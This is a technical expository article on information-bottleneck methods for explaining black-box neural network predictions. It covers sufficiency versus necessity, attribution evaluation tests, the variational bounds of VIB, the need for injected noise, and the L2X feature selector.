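# Information-bottleneck objectives for explaining black-box models

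## What a post-hoc explanation claims and how the claim is tested

An information-bottleneck explanation shows which parts of an input a trained model needs for its output. To produce one, a researcher blocks as much of the input as possible, by deleting parts of it or adding noise to them, while keeping the model's output close to what it was. The explanation is whatever still gets through. For a photograph that an image classifier labels as a goldfish, it is usually a heatmap laid over the photograph. For a film review that a text classifier labels as positive, it may be a list of ten words. The name comes from information theory, which defines "as much as possible" exactly. The method limits mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

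The explained models are mostly neural networks with millions of parameters, and they are called black boxes because nobody can read the reason for a particular output off those parameters. To produce a post-hoc explanation, a researcher keeps the trained model's parameters fixed and studies how the output responds when the input, or some activation inside the network, changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes this from interpretability, which it defines as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. It also distinguishes post-hoc explanation from causal analysis. For example, if an explanation of a bank's lending model gives an applicant's income a high score, that score describes the model's output relative to some chosen comparison, such as the same application with an average income.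 If her income really rose, her savings might rise too, and a score that comes from changing only the income column does not account for that.

Bottleneck explanations are usually local, meaning that each concerns one output for one input. Many are attribution maps, which score every input feature by how much it matters to the output. A feature is any unit that someone can keep or remove, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or a table column. Other methods select a few features. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, L2X, which picks *k* features for each input, where the user chooses *k*. One of the paper's synthetic datasets shows why it can help to judge features as a set. Each input is ten numbers, and the label depends on the product of the first two. Neither number alone carries any information about the label, but the pair does.

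Good selections are hard to find. A 100-word review contains about 17 trillion sets of ten words, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) notes that finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard for general models, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Many methods therefore gradually adjust a mask *m*, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each feature passes through. The user can treat the finished mask as an attribution map or select the features with the *k* largest entries.

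All of this depends on how a feature's absence is defined, because most models accept only complete inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 existing methods that simulate removing features. Some replace a feature with zero or another neutral value, some average over values drawn from a distribution, and some train a separate model for each subset of features. The methods also differ in which model behaviour they track and how they turn the results into scores. These choices affect the explanations in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods can disagree that much without either being wrong, since they may measure slightly different things.

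### Sufficient, necessary or plausible

Someone who highlights a patch of an image to explain why a model classified it as "goldfish" could be claiming that the patch is enough to produce the output (sufficiency), that the output would collapse without the patch (necessity), or that the patch is where a sensible person would look (plausibility).

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* gives exact definitions of sufficiency and necessity. Let *v*(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their values and all the others take replacement values. Then *v*(all) is the original output and *v*(none) is a baseline, the average output when nothing of the input remains. The set S is sufficient, within a tolerance ε, if

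|*v*(all) − *v*(S)| ≤ ε,

so that S alone gives nearly the original output. It is necessary, within the same tolerance, if

|*v*(all except S) − *v*(none)| ≤ ε,

so that removing S takes the output down to the baseline even though everything else is still there.

A model with two features shows that these can differ. It outputs 1 if either feature is present. For comparison, a second model outputs 1 only if both are present. The input to explain contains both features, and removing a feature means setting it to absent.

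| Features kept | Output of the "either" model | Output of the "both" model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the "either" model, each feature is sufficient by itself. Neither is necessary by itself, because the other keeps the output at 1, so the smallest necessary set is the pair. In the "both" model, each feature is necessary by itself, and the smallest sufficient set is the pair. A method that reports "the important features" of the "either" model can therefore correctly return one feature or two, depending on whether it defines importance as sufficiency or necessity.

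The 2024 paper proposes minimising a weighted sum of the two gaps, α times the sufficiency gap plus (1 − α) times the necessity gap. On the "either" model, the pair scores 0 and a single feature scores 1 − α, so minimising the sum favours the pair for any α strictly between 0 and 1, if the size limit allows two features.

A bottleneck objective favors information that is sufficient for the output. It rewards preserving the output and penalizes the amount of information let through, so on the "either" model the best solution keeps one feature and drops the other, and it doesn't matter which. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) presents IBA, a method that adds noise inside a frozen image classifier. The paper acknowledges that when a photograph shows several instances of the same object, IBA may likewise discard some of the evidence for the class. It guarantees that a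 region with a score of zero is not necessary for the prediction, but notes that the network may still use such a region when no noise is present. In the same way, the "either" model responds to the dropped feature even though that feature is not necessary for its output.

Other definitions of necessity give other numbers. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures a feature's necessity by changing that feature alone and counting how often the output changes. For the "either" model with both features present, the output never changes, so each feature's necessity is zero. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a probabilistic version, in which a feature's necessity for an output is the probability that the feature is present given that output. If each feature occurs independently in half of all inputs, the first feature's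 necessity for an output of 1 from the "either" model is 2/3. The two results are consistent because the zero describes one input and the 2/3 describes a population of inputs.

Plausibility, by contrast, is how well the explanation matches a person's expectations, regardless of the model. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier outputs "car" because of the road, an accurate map highlights the road, and to most people that map looks wrong. An inaccurate map that looks right is probably more dangerous. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps from several popular attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no access to the model, and found some of them strikingly similar. Edges tend to outline objects, so such a map looks reasonable whatever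 the network does.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that its scores match what the explained model uses. Sufficiency and necessity are two ways to make faithfulness precise. Plausibility, meaning how sensible the scores look to people, does not measure it. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025), a study of deepfake detection, reports only moderate agreement between bottleneck maps and the regions that human annotators considered important. This could be because the maps are poor or because the detector relies on artefacts that people miss.

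### The tests

An attribution map cannot be checked against a known correct answer. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) observes that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, most often with a removal test, in which they delete or restore features in the order of their scores and observe how the explained model's output changes.

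Petsiuk and colleagues defined the deletion and insertion curves. For the deletion curve, the tester replaces pixels with a constant value, highest score first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A small area under the curve is good. For the insertion curve, the tester starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. Deletion addresses necessity by measuring how fast the output falls as the top features are removed, while insertion addresses sufficiency by measuring how few features bring the output back.

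The degradation score of Schulz and colleagues combines tests of necessity and sufficiency in one number. They divide the image into square tiles, rank the tiles by total score, and remove them one at a time, once with the most relevant first (MoRF) and once with the least relevant first (LeRF). The score is the area between the two resulting curves of model output, rescaled so that the model's average top probability on intact images is 1 and its average output on fully degraded images is 0. The MoRF curve is a deletion curve and is evidence about necessity. The LeRF curve is evidence about sufficiency because the highest-scored tiles stay in the image longest. It is an insertion curve read backwards, except for what fills the removed tiles.

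Adding a third feature that the "either" model ignores shows the difference between the two claims. One map might rank the two real features first and second, while another ranks the ignored feature between them. Both maps do equally well under insertion, since restoring the first feature brings the output to 1, and their LeRF curves are also identical. The second map does worse under deletion, because the output stays at 1 until all three features are removed, whereas with the first map it drops after two. A method that finds one sufficient feature but ranks the rest poorly can therefore get a perfect insertion curve and a mediocre deletion curve.

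Sensitivity-n tests the sizes of the scores, whereas the curves use only their order. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) say that a map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of *n* features, the scores add up to the drop in output when those features are removed. No method they compared satisfies this for every *n* on a nonlinear model, so they instead measure the correlation between the summed scores and the drop in output, using 100 random sets for each *n* and averaging over about a thousand inputs. The test removes features from an otherwise complete input, so it is closest to a test of necessity, though it measures the size of the effect rather than checking for a collapse to the baseline.

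A perfect result is impossible for the "either" model because no pair of scores meets the requirements for both *n* = 1 and *n* = 2. Removing one feature changes nothing, so for *n* = 1 both scores must be 0. Removing both features lowers the output by 1, so for *n* = 2 the scores must add up to 1.

All of these tests run the frozen model on damaged inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to address this problem. The tester replaces the highest-scored fraction of pixels with the mean colour in every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and records how far their accuracy falls. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, reached 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the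 original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, while retrained networks still reached 63.53%.

ROAR tests necessity in a changed sense, measuring whether the removed pixels held information about the label that the remaining pixels lack. It uses networks other than the one being explained, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires a lot of computation, because every attribution method needs new networks at every level of removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which moves IBA's bottleneck to the input, therefore ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, whose images are very small. The test has remained common despite a bias towards blurry maps, which *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) documents.

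Weight randomisation tests whether the map depends on the model at all. This is a precondition for faithfulness, but the test addresses none of the three claims directly. Adebayo and colleagues replace the network's learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or one layer at a time, and measure how similar the new map is to the old one. A map that hardly changes cannot describe what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that modifies the network's gradients, failed the test because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. A method that passes may still be wrong about which features matter.

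Overlap with bounding boxes tests plausibility. People have drawn rectangles around the objects in many ImageNet photographs. For a rectangle containing *n* pixels, Schulz and colleagues calculate what share of the *n* highest-scored pixels falls inside it. They use only photographs in which the rectangle covers less than a third of the image. The pointing game, which Petsiuk and colleagues also report, is a coarser version that counts a hit if the single highest-scored point lies inside the box. These scores reflect faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object and not on its surroundings, but the explanation is supposed to show whether it does.

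In the human guessing test, people see only the selected features and try to guess the model's output. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) reports a test in which 30 university students judged 50 film reviews, each cut down to ten key words. The students' guesses matched the review's true label 90.10% of the time with words chosen by AIM, the paper's own method, against 83.03% for L2X and 84.13% for LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around each input. The researchers used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a guess that matched the label also matched the classifier's output. The test measures whether the selected words are sufficient for a human reader. A student can tell from words such as "dull" and "wasted" that a review is negative, whether or not the classifier would reach the same output from the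 ten words alone.

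## The information bottleneck and the bounds that made it computable, 1999 to 2017

A student who guesses a review's label from ten words has learned something about the label from those words, and information theory can express how much. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone has observed anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. With natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a classifier labels half of all reviews positive, its output has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose that ten words always leave a person 90% sure of the output, one way or the other. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the words supplied 0.53 bits. This reduction is the mutual information between the words T and the output Y,

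I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T),

where H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows T.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order matters. From a 90/10 split to a 50/50 split the divergence is 0.53 bits, and in the other direction it is 0.74 bits. The first of these numbers also appeared in the review example, because mutual information is an average KL divergence, from what a person believes after seeing T to what she believed before. The same holds for the information that T carries about an input X:

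I(X;T) = average over x of KL(p(t|x), p(t)).

Here p(t|x) is the distribution of T for one particular input, and p(t) is its distribution over all inputs.

### The objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a principled way to summarise a signal. The existing theory of lossy compression finds the shortest description of a signal for a given amount of error, but someone must first define which errors matter. This is difficult for recorded speech, because a transcript keeps every word with far less information than the sound wave but loses the speaker's voice. Tishby and colleagues used a second variable, Y, to define what is relevant. A good summary keeps the words if Y is the transcript, or the voice if Y is the speaker's identity.

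With T as the summary, the objective is to choose T so as to maximise

I(T;Y) − β I(X;T).

The first term rewards information about Y, and the second subtracts β for every bit of information T keeps about the input. Tishby and colleagues put β on the other term and minimised I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), so a larger β means less compression in their paper and more compression here. It is less clear why both terms should be mutual information. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey, notes that intuition seems to have motivated the choice, and that a connection with a well-defined coding problem appeared only later.

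T may depend only on the input X and random noise, and given X it must be independent of the output Y. T therefore cannot hold more information about Y than it holds about X.

In an explanation, Y is the model's output, not the true label. The two differ most when the model is wrong. If a classifier that recognises cars by the road labels an empty road "car", an objective built on the true label does not reward keeping the road.

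A model small enough to work through by hand shows what the objective selects. Its input X is two independent fair bits, and it outputs the first bit and ignores the second.

| What T shows | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Second bit | 0 | 1 | −β |
| Both bits | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2β |

At β = 0 the objective does not penalize information, so showing both bits scores as well as showing only the first. For any β between 0 and 1, showing only the first bit, which is the right explanation, scores highest. At β = 1 it ties with showing nothing, and above 1 showing nothing scores highest.

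So in this example, changing β makes the solution jump rather than change gradually. In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) prove that the same happens whenever Y is a discrete function of X. The score cannot exceed (1 − β)H(Y), and a T that copies the output reaches that limit for every β from 0 to 1. They also trained a network with a two-unit bottleneck on the handwritten digits in MNIST. Varying β produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster for each digit, and total collapse. The collapse came at β ≈ 0.45 instead of the theoretical 1, which they put down to practical details of the optimisation.

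They fix this by squaring the I(X;T) term and maximising I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)². In the two-bit example, suppose T shows the first bit with probability α and a blank otherwise. Both mutual informations are then α bits, so the score is α − βα², which is highest at α = 1/(2β) once β exceeds one half. Raising β now gradually reduces the amount of information shown. But this doesn't make the explanation better, because it only hides the same bit more often.

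These results matter for explanation because a classifier's top class is always a function of its input. If Y is a class drawn at random from the model's output probabilities, the results hold approximately as long as the model is nearly certain. T can also get the best possible score by copying the output, such as the word "goldfish", which explains nothing about the photograph. Explanation methods therefore restrict T to something made from the input's own features, such as a masked photograph or a noisy activation.

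Requiring T to consist of features changes the scores. The "both" model outputs 1 only when both features are present. If each is present independently in half of all inputs, the output has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Showing both features then scores 0.81 − 2β, showing one scores 0.31 − β, and showing neither scores 0. Showing both scores highest until β reaches about 0.41, and showing neither scores highest after that, so no value of β selects one feature alone. Without the restriction, T could copy the output and keep a positive score up to β = 1.

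### The two bounds

Nobody can compute either term of the objective for an image classifier. I(T;Y) requires p(y|t), the true probability of each output given T, and I(X;T) requires p(t). Both distributions are averages over every possible input. Tishby and colleagues gave an iterative algorithm that alternates between the unknown distributions, grouping inputs with similar outputs, but it needs the full table of probabilities. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) notes that the calculation had been feasible only when the variables were all discrete or jointly Gaussian.

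Their method, VIB, replaces each unknown distribution with one that a computer can evaluate. This introduces an error, but the sign of the error is known because KL divergence is never negative.

The lower bound on I(T;Y) comes first. Writing E for the average over inputs, outputs and noise, the definition of mutual information gives

I(T;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|t)].

Now let q(y|t) be the prediction of some reader, meaning anything that takes T and returns a probability for each output. Replacing p with q changes the second term by

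E[log p(y|t)] − E[log q(y|t)] = average over t of KL(p(y|t), q(y|t)) ≥ 0.

The replacement can therefore only lower the value:

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|t)].

The gap between the two sides of the bound is the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the reader's. H(Y) does not depend on T, so it does not affect the optimisation. The remaining term is the negative of the cross-entropy, the loss already used to train classifiers.

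The upper bound on I(X;T) works the same way. In

I(X;T) = E[log p(t|x)] − E[log p(t)],

the first term is easy, since whoever designs T knows how it depends on x. The second contains the unknown p(t). Replace it with a reference distribution s(t), which can be any simple distribution, such as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Since

E[log p(t)] − E[log s(t)] = KL(p(t), s(t)) ≥ 0,

it follows that

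I(X;T) = average over x of KL(p(t|x), s(t)) − KL(p(t), s(t)) ≤ average over x of KL(p(t|x), s(t)).

The slack equals KL(p(t), s(t)). It is zero only if the reference distribution equals the true distribution of T, which Tishby and colleagues had already stated as a lemma.

Putting the bounds together gives a loss that a computer can minimise. For one input x it is

E[−log q(y|t)] + β KL(p(t|x), s(t)).

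VIB averages this objective over a training set. To explain a single prediction, one can minimise it for that input alone. The second term is then that input's contribution to the upper bound.

The two-bit model shows how loose the bounds can be. Suppose T reveals the first bit, so both mutual informations are 1 bit. A reader that gives the correct output a probability of 0.9 yields a lower bound of 0.85 bits. A reference distribution that assigns a probability of 0.75 to a 1, when the true probability is 0.5, yields an upper bound of 1.21 bits. At β = 0.5, the true score is 0.5 and the computed score is about 0.24.

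Both errors push the computed score down, so the true score is at least as good as the computed one. But the T with the best computed score may not have the best true score, because the slack differs from one T to another. An optimiser can raise the computed score by reducing the slack, either by making T look more like the reference distribution or by making it easier for the reader to use. The bound on I(X;T) also affects how to interpret a heatmap in bits. If the bound for the whole of T is close to zero, almost no information gets through on average. A large value is weaker evidence that information gets through, since some of it may be slack.

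Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016), in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*, found the same bound independently and applied it to image patches with simpler models. Alemi and colleagues used neural networks. In VIB, one network takes the input and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component of T, and T is then μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Because the randomness comes from ε, which has no parameters, the computer can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would change the loss. With a standard Gaussian as the reference, the cost of one component is

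½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

A component with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term, since it is pure noise whatever the input. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits.

VIB was designed to train better classifiers, so its Y is the true label. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues reported an error of 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network of similar design. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits get through and T can no longer distinguish ten digits. For ImageNet, they trained new layers containing a bottleneck on features from an existing network, Inception-ResNet-v2. The best setting reached 80.12% accuracy with about 45 bits per image, compared with 78.87% accuracy and more than 10,000 bits at β = 0. The original network, with no bottleneck, reached 80.4%. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so 45 is small,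 which suggests that a classifier needs very little of what its features contain. But the new layers were trained to work with a bottleneck, and an existing network trained without one may need more.

Later work has tried to tighten the bound. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) keeps the two terms of the VIB loss and subtracts a third term, the smaller of the label's entropy and the entropy of the classifier's predictions.

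### Why the bottleneck needs noise

Scaling features down without adding noise removes no information. For example, multiplying a pixel by a mask value *m* of 0.001 makes it almost invisible, but dividing by 0.001 recovers it exactly, because real numbers have infinitely many digits. Any deterministic map that can be undone likewise preserves all the information in its input.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove a general version of this. If the input has a continuous distribution and the network uses smooth, strictly increasing activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, then I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The objective is then infinite for almost all weights too, so an optimiser cannot use it to choose between them.

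Each pixel in a digital image takes one of a limited number of values, so the images are discrete and I(X;T) is finite. But as long as no two images produce the same T, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the images, whatever the weights. It changes only when two images start or stop producing the same T. Amjad and Geiger point out that the objective is therefore piecewise constant, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot optimize it.

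Noise fixes both problems. Suppose a pixel X has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and T = *m*X + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Then

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + *m*²) bits.

With noise added, the information that gets through falls smoothly as the mask closes, from 0.5 bits at *m* = 1 to 0.007 bits at *m* = 0.1 and zero at *m* = 0, because the noise hides the fine digits. Amjad and Geiger conclude that the good results reported for networks trained with bottleneck objectives are due more to changes such as added noise and substitute cost functions than to the bottleneck principle itself.

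The amount of information then depends on the noise. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) examined this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, which disputes a claim that networks compress their inputs as they train. The researchers who made that claim had computed mutual information in networks without noise by sorting each activation into a limited number of bins, which has roughly the same effect as adding noise. Saxe and colleagues found that the apparent compression depended mainly on the activation function. Networks with tanh units compressed, while those with the more common ReLU units mostly did not. The paper also describes a family of linear networks that produce identical outputs from the same inputs but have different mutual information if one assumes noise in their hidden layers.

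Their criticism concerns noise that exists only in the analyst's calculation. By contrast, a method such as IBA injects noise into the network while producing the explanation, so its mutual information is well defined, but it describes the network with the noise added. Two networks with identical outputs on every clean input could therefore receive different maps, because their hidden activations tolerate noise differently. That would be a fault in a claim about the inputs and outputs alone, but could be informative in a claim about how the network computes its outputs.

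### Two kinds of reader

The lower bound on I(T;Y) holds for any decoder that predicts Y from T, so a method for explaining an existing model can either train a new decoder or use the model itself. VIB trains its decoder together with everything else because the goal is a new classifier. VIBI, which trains a selector to choose features, also trains a new network to predict the explained model's output from T. IBA instead feeds T to the explained model, with its parameters frozen.

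Training a new network to predict Y from T can tighten the bound, which approaches the true I(T;Y) as the network's q(y|t) approaches p(y|t). The result measures whether T contains the information in any form that the new network can learn to use. The frozen model cannot adapt, so the bound may stay loose, but the loss measures whether this particular model still produces its output from T.

Amjad and Geiger show why the form of the information matters. Mutual information does not change under reversible recoding, so a photograph has the same I(T;Y) after its pixels are scrambled in a fixed order. A network trained on scrambled photographs could learn to use them, but the original classifier would probably fail. Chalk and colleagues see an advantage in limiting the decoder, because T can contain information that no one knows how to extract. A simple decoder steers the optimisation towards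 a T from which extraction is easy. They had in mind decoders such as linear regression, but the argument also applies to a frozen model, which can use T in only one fixed way.

The two choices give different results when one feature duplicates another. Let X₁ be a fair bit, let X₂ always equal X₁, and let the model use only X₁. The model's top class Y equals X₁ and gets a probability of 0.99. We hide a feature by replacing it with a random bit. The last two columns give each reader's cross-entropy in bits; lower is better.

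| What T shows | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) | Trained reader | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| X₂ only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.33 |

The trained reader learns to copy whichever feature it receives, so it does as well with X₂ as with X₁. An explanation that highlights X₂ therefore gets a perfect score even though the model never uses X₂. When the frozen model is given X₂ and a random bit in place of X₁, it is confidently wrong half the time, and its loss is no better than when it is shown no features. In this example, only scoring with the frozen model identifies the feature that the model uses.

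Real inputs contain many features that carry similar information. Suppose a sentiment classifier relies entirely on the "9/10" at the end of a review. If reviews with high ratings also often contain "wonderful", a trained reader could predict the classifier's output fairly well from that word alone, and a selector might choose it.

In the mutual information columns, showing both features gives 1 bit, the same as showing one, because the second adds nothing new. The exact objective therefore gives all three non-empty selections the same score, 1 − β. The computed bound usually breaks the tie. If the reference distribution treats the two features as independent fair bits, the bound for showing both is 2 bits, 1 bit more than the true mutual information. The preference for a single copy then comes from the approximation rather than the information bottleneck principle.

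A frozen reader also changes the meaning of β. With the trained reader, showing X₁ instead of nothing lowers the loss by 1 bit, so the objective favours showing it until β reaches 1. With the frozen reader, showing X₁ lowers the loss by about 3.3 bits, because the loss heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The same β can therefore produce explanations of different lengths, so comparing two methods at equal β is not very informative.

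The frozen model also has a weakness, because its output on a damaged input depends on how the input was damaged. Suppose a hidden feature is replaced with 0 instead of a random bit, and X₁ is 0 in the input being explained. The model still outputs 0 when nothing is shown, so the explanation that reveals the least is empty, even though the model reads X₁ every time. A trained reader would avoid this error on average, because inputs where the output is 1 would produce the same blank T.

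Mutual information cannot show which duplicate the model uses, because it depends only on how often each combination of input and output occurs, not on how the model computes the output. A second model that read X₂ and ignored X₁ would produce the same outputs on the same data, so every mutual information in the table would be the same. Telling the two models apart requires running them on inputs where X₁ and X₂ differ, and the data contains no such inputs.

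## Choosing a few features with a trained selector, 2018 to 2020

L2X explains a frozen model using a trained reader and only the first of the two bounds. Chen and colleagues fix the number of features, *k*, and look for the selection that maximises I(T;Y), where T is the *k* selected features and Y is a class drawn from the explained model's output probabilities. The objective has no β or compression term because *k* already limits how much information T can carry. VIBI added the compression term a year later and kept most of L2X's method.

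The selection can differ from one input to the next. Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector picks, for each input x, the set S with the smallest

E[−log p(Y|x_S)],

where x_S is the selected part of x and the average is over classes drawn from the model's output for the whole of x. With logarithms to base 2, this is the average number of bits it takes to communicate the model's output to someone who knows only the selected features. Suppose the model is 99% sure that a review is positive. Ten words that make "positive" 90% likely score 0.18 bits, and ten words that leave it at 50% score 1 bit, so the selector should prefer the first ten.

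Nobody knows p(Y|x_S) for a neural network, and it is a different distribution for every possible set of features. L2X therefore trains a single network as the reader for all of them. The reader takes an input of the usual size in which every unselected feature is zero. For text, the zeros replace the vector of numbers that represents the word. The loss for one input is

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|*m* ⊙ x),

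where p is the explained model's output, q is the reader's, the sum runs over the classes, and ⊙ means multiplying each feature by its mask value. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that minimising this loss amounts to maximising a lower bound on a likelihood, with the fixed classifier supplying the labels. In plainer terms, one network learns to imitate the explained model from masked inputs while another learns what to leave unmasked. The explained model only has to supply its output for each complete training input, so L2X needs no labels and no access to the model's parameters or gradients.

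### How a network learns to select

Gradient-based training requires a small change in the selector's parameters to produce a small change in the loss. But a word is either in the selection or not, so a small change in the selector's output usually changes nothing. Averaging the loss over every possible set would solve this, but there are far too many sets. L2X and VIBI both use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a mask of numbers between 0 and 1:

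1. The selector takes the input and outputs a probability p_j for each feature. The probabilities add up to 1.
2. For each feature, the computer draws a random number u_j between 0 and 1 and calculates g_j = −ln(−ln u_j).
3. It adds g_j to ln p_j. The feature with the largest sum is a random draw from the selector's probabilities, so a feature with p_j = 0.6 comes out on top 60% of the time.
4. Instead of keeping only that feature, it divides every sum by a temperature τ, exponentiates, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives each feature a value c_j.
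5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random numbers until it has *k* sets of values. The mask value *m*_j is the largest of the *k* values of c_j.
6. It multiplies each feature by its mask value and passes the result to the reader.

As in VIB, the randomness has no parameters of its own, so gradient-based training works.

Suppose a three-word review has selector probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The sums in step 3 are −0.14, 0.30 and −2.22, so this draw favours the second word. At a temperature of 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used, the three values are 0.01, 0.99 and 0.00, which is close to selecting only the second word. At 0.7, one of the temperatures that VIBI's developers tried, they are 0.34, 0.64 and 0.02. A higher temperature gives smoother gradients, but the reader also receives the other words at lower weights.

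The *k* draws are independent, so they can land on the same feature, and Chen and colleagues note that the scheme selects at most *k* features. If the selector divides its probability equally among five words and *k* is 5, five clean draws select 3.4 different words on average and select all five only 4% of the time. After training, the explanation is the *k* highest-scoring features, with no sampling, so the reader has mostly trained on shorter selections than users get.

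Explaining a new input takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and the similar Kernel SHAP run the explained model thousands of times. Chen and colleagues timed 10,000 explanations on each of their synthetic datasets, and L2X was much faster than both, even with its training time included. But L2X uses the same selector for all inputs. The selector learns which features usually matter, so it might do badly on an unusual input that the explained model handles in an unusual way.

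### What L2X found

On synthetic data the correct explanation is known, at least if the explained network has learned the rule that generated the labels. In one of the four datasets, each input has ten features, and the first determines which of the others matter. If its value comes from one cluster, features 2 to 5 determine the label, and if it comes from the other, features 6 to 9 do. The correct five features therefore vary by input. Chen and colleagues compared the methods by how highly they ranked the true features. L2X did better than all five alternatives on this dataset and on one with a nonlinear sum of four features. It tied for best with DeepLIFT and SHAP on the dataset where the label depends on a product of two features.

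They then explained a convolutional network that classifies IMDB film reviews with 90% accuracy. When they fed the ten selected words back to this network, with zeros for the rest of the review, its output matched the original for 90.8% of reviews. This match rate, which they call post-hoc accuracy, tests whether the selected words are sufficient to preserve the model's output. The test is fairly demanding because L2X trains its selector with a different reader, and the explained model was never trained on masked reviews. For a second classifier, which reads reviews sentence by sentence, a single selected sentence preserved the output about 85% of the time.

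People who saw only the ten words agreed with the first model on 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% reported for people who read whole reviews. When a selection looked neutral to the annotators, Chen and colleagues counted it as neither positive nor negative.

The paper also tests L2X on a network trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, selecting four of the 49 patches in each image. The network's prediction from those four patches matched its prediction from the full image for 95.8% of images. The paper gives results only for L2X on the review and digit models, so it is hard to say how much of this agreement is due to good selection. Four random patches would be a useful comparison.

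Replacing hidden features with zeros causes a problem for these images because their black background is also zero in raw pixels. Showing an empty patch therefore has the same effect as hiding it. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in what is missing on the left. A selector can highlight that empty space, but the reader receives the same input either way, so the loss does not directly reward it.

### When the score is mutual information

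Covert and colleagues work out what must be true before L2X's objective can be read as mutual information. The explained model's output must be the true probability of Y given the whole input, and the reader's output must be the true probability of Y given the selected features:

f(x) = p(Y|X = x) and F(x_S) = p(Y|X_S = x_S),

where f is the explained model and F the reader. If Y is the real-world label, the first condition demands a perfect model. If Y is a class drawn from the model's own output, it holds by definition, and the score is about information on the output. That leaves the second condition. To meet it, the reader's prediction from ten words must equal the model's average output over all reviews that have those words in those positions.

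L2X may not meet this condition because its reader trains only on the sets that the selector chooses, and the selector chooses them using the whole input. Consider again the "either" model, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two features is present. Suppose each feature is independently present in half of all inputs, and *k* is 1. A good selector shows a present feature whenever there is one, so the reader receives an absent feature only when both are absent, and it learns to predict 0 from that feature. But the true probability of 0 given one absent feature is only one half. The two networks reach a perfect loss, which suggests that a single feature always determines the output. This is false when both features are absent, because the output would change to 1 if the hidden feature were present.

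In this example, the reader gets the missing information from the selector's pattern of choices. In a more serious version, called label leakage, the choice of features reveals the output even if their contents are irrelevant. As a remedy, Covert and colleagues suggest training the reader on random sets of features chosen independently of the input.

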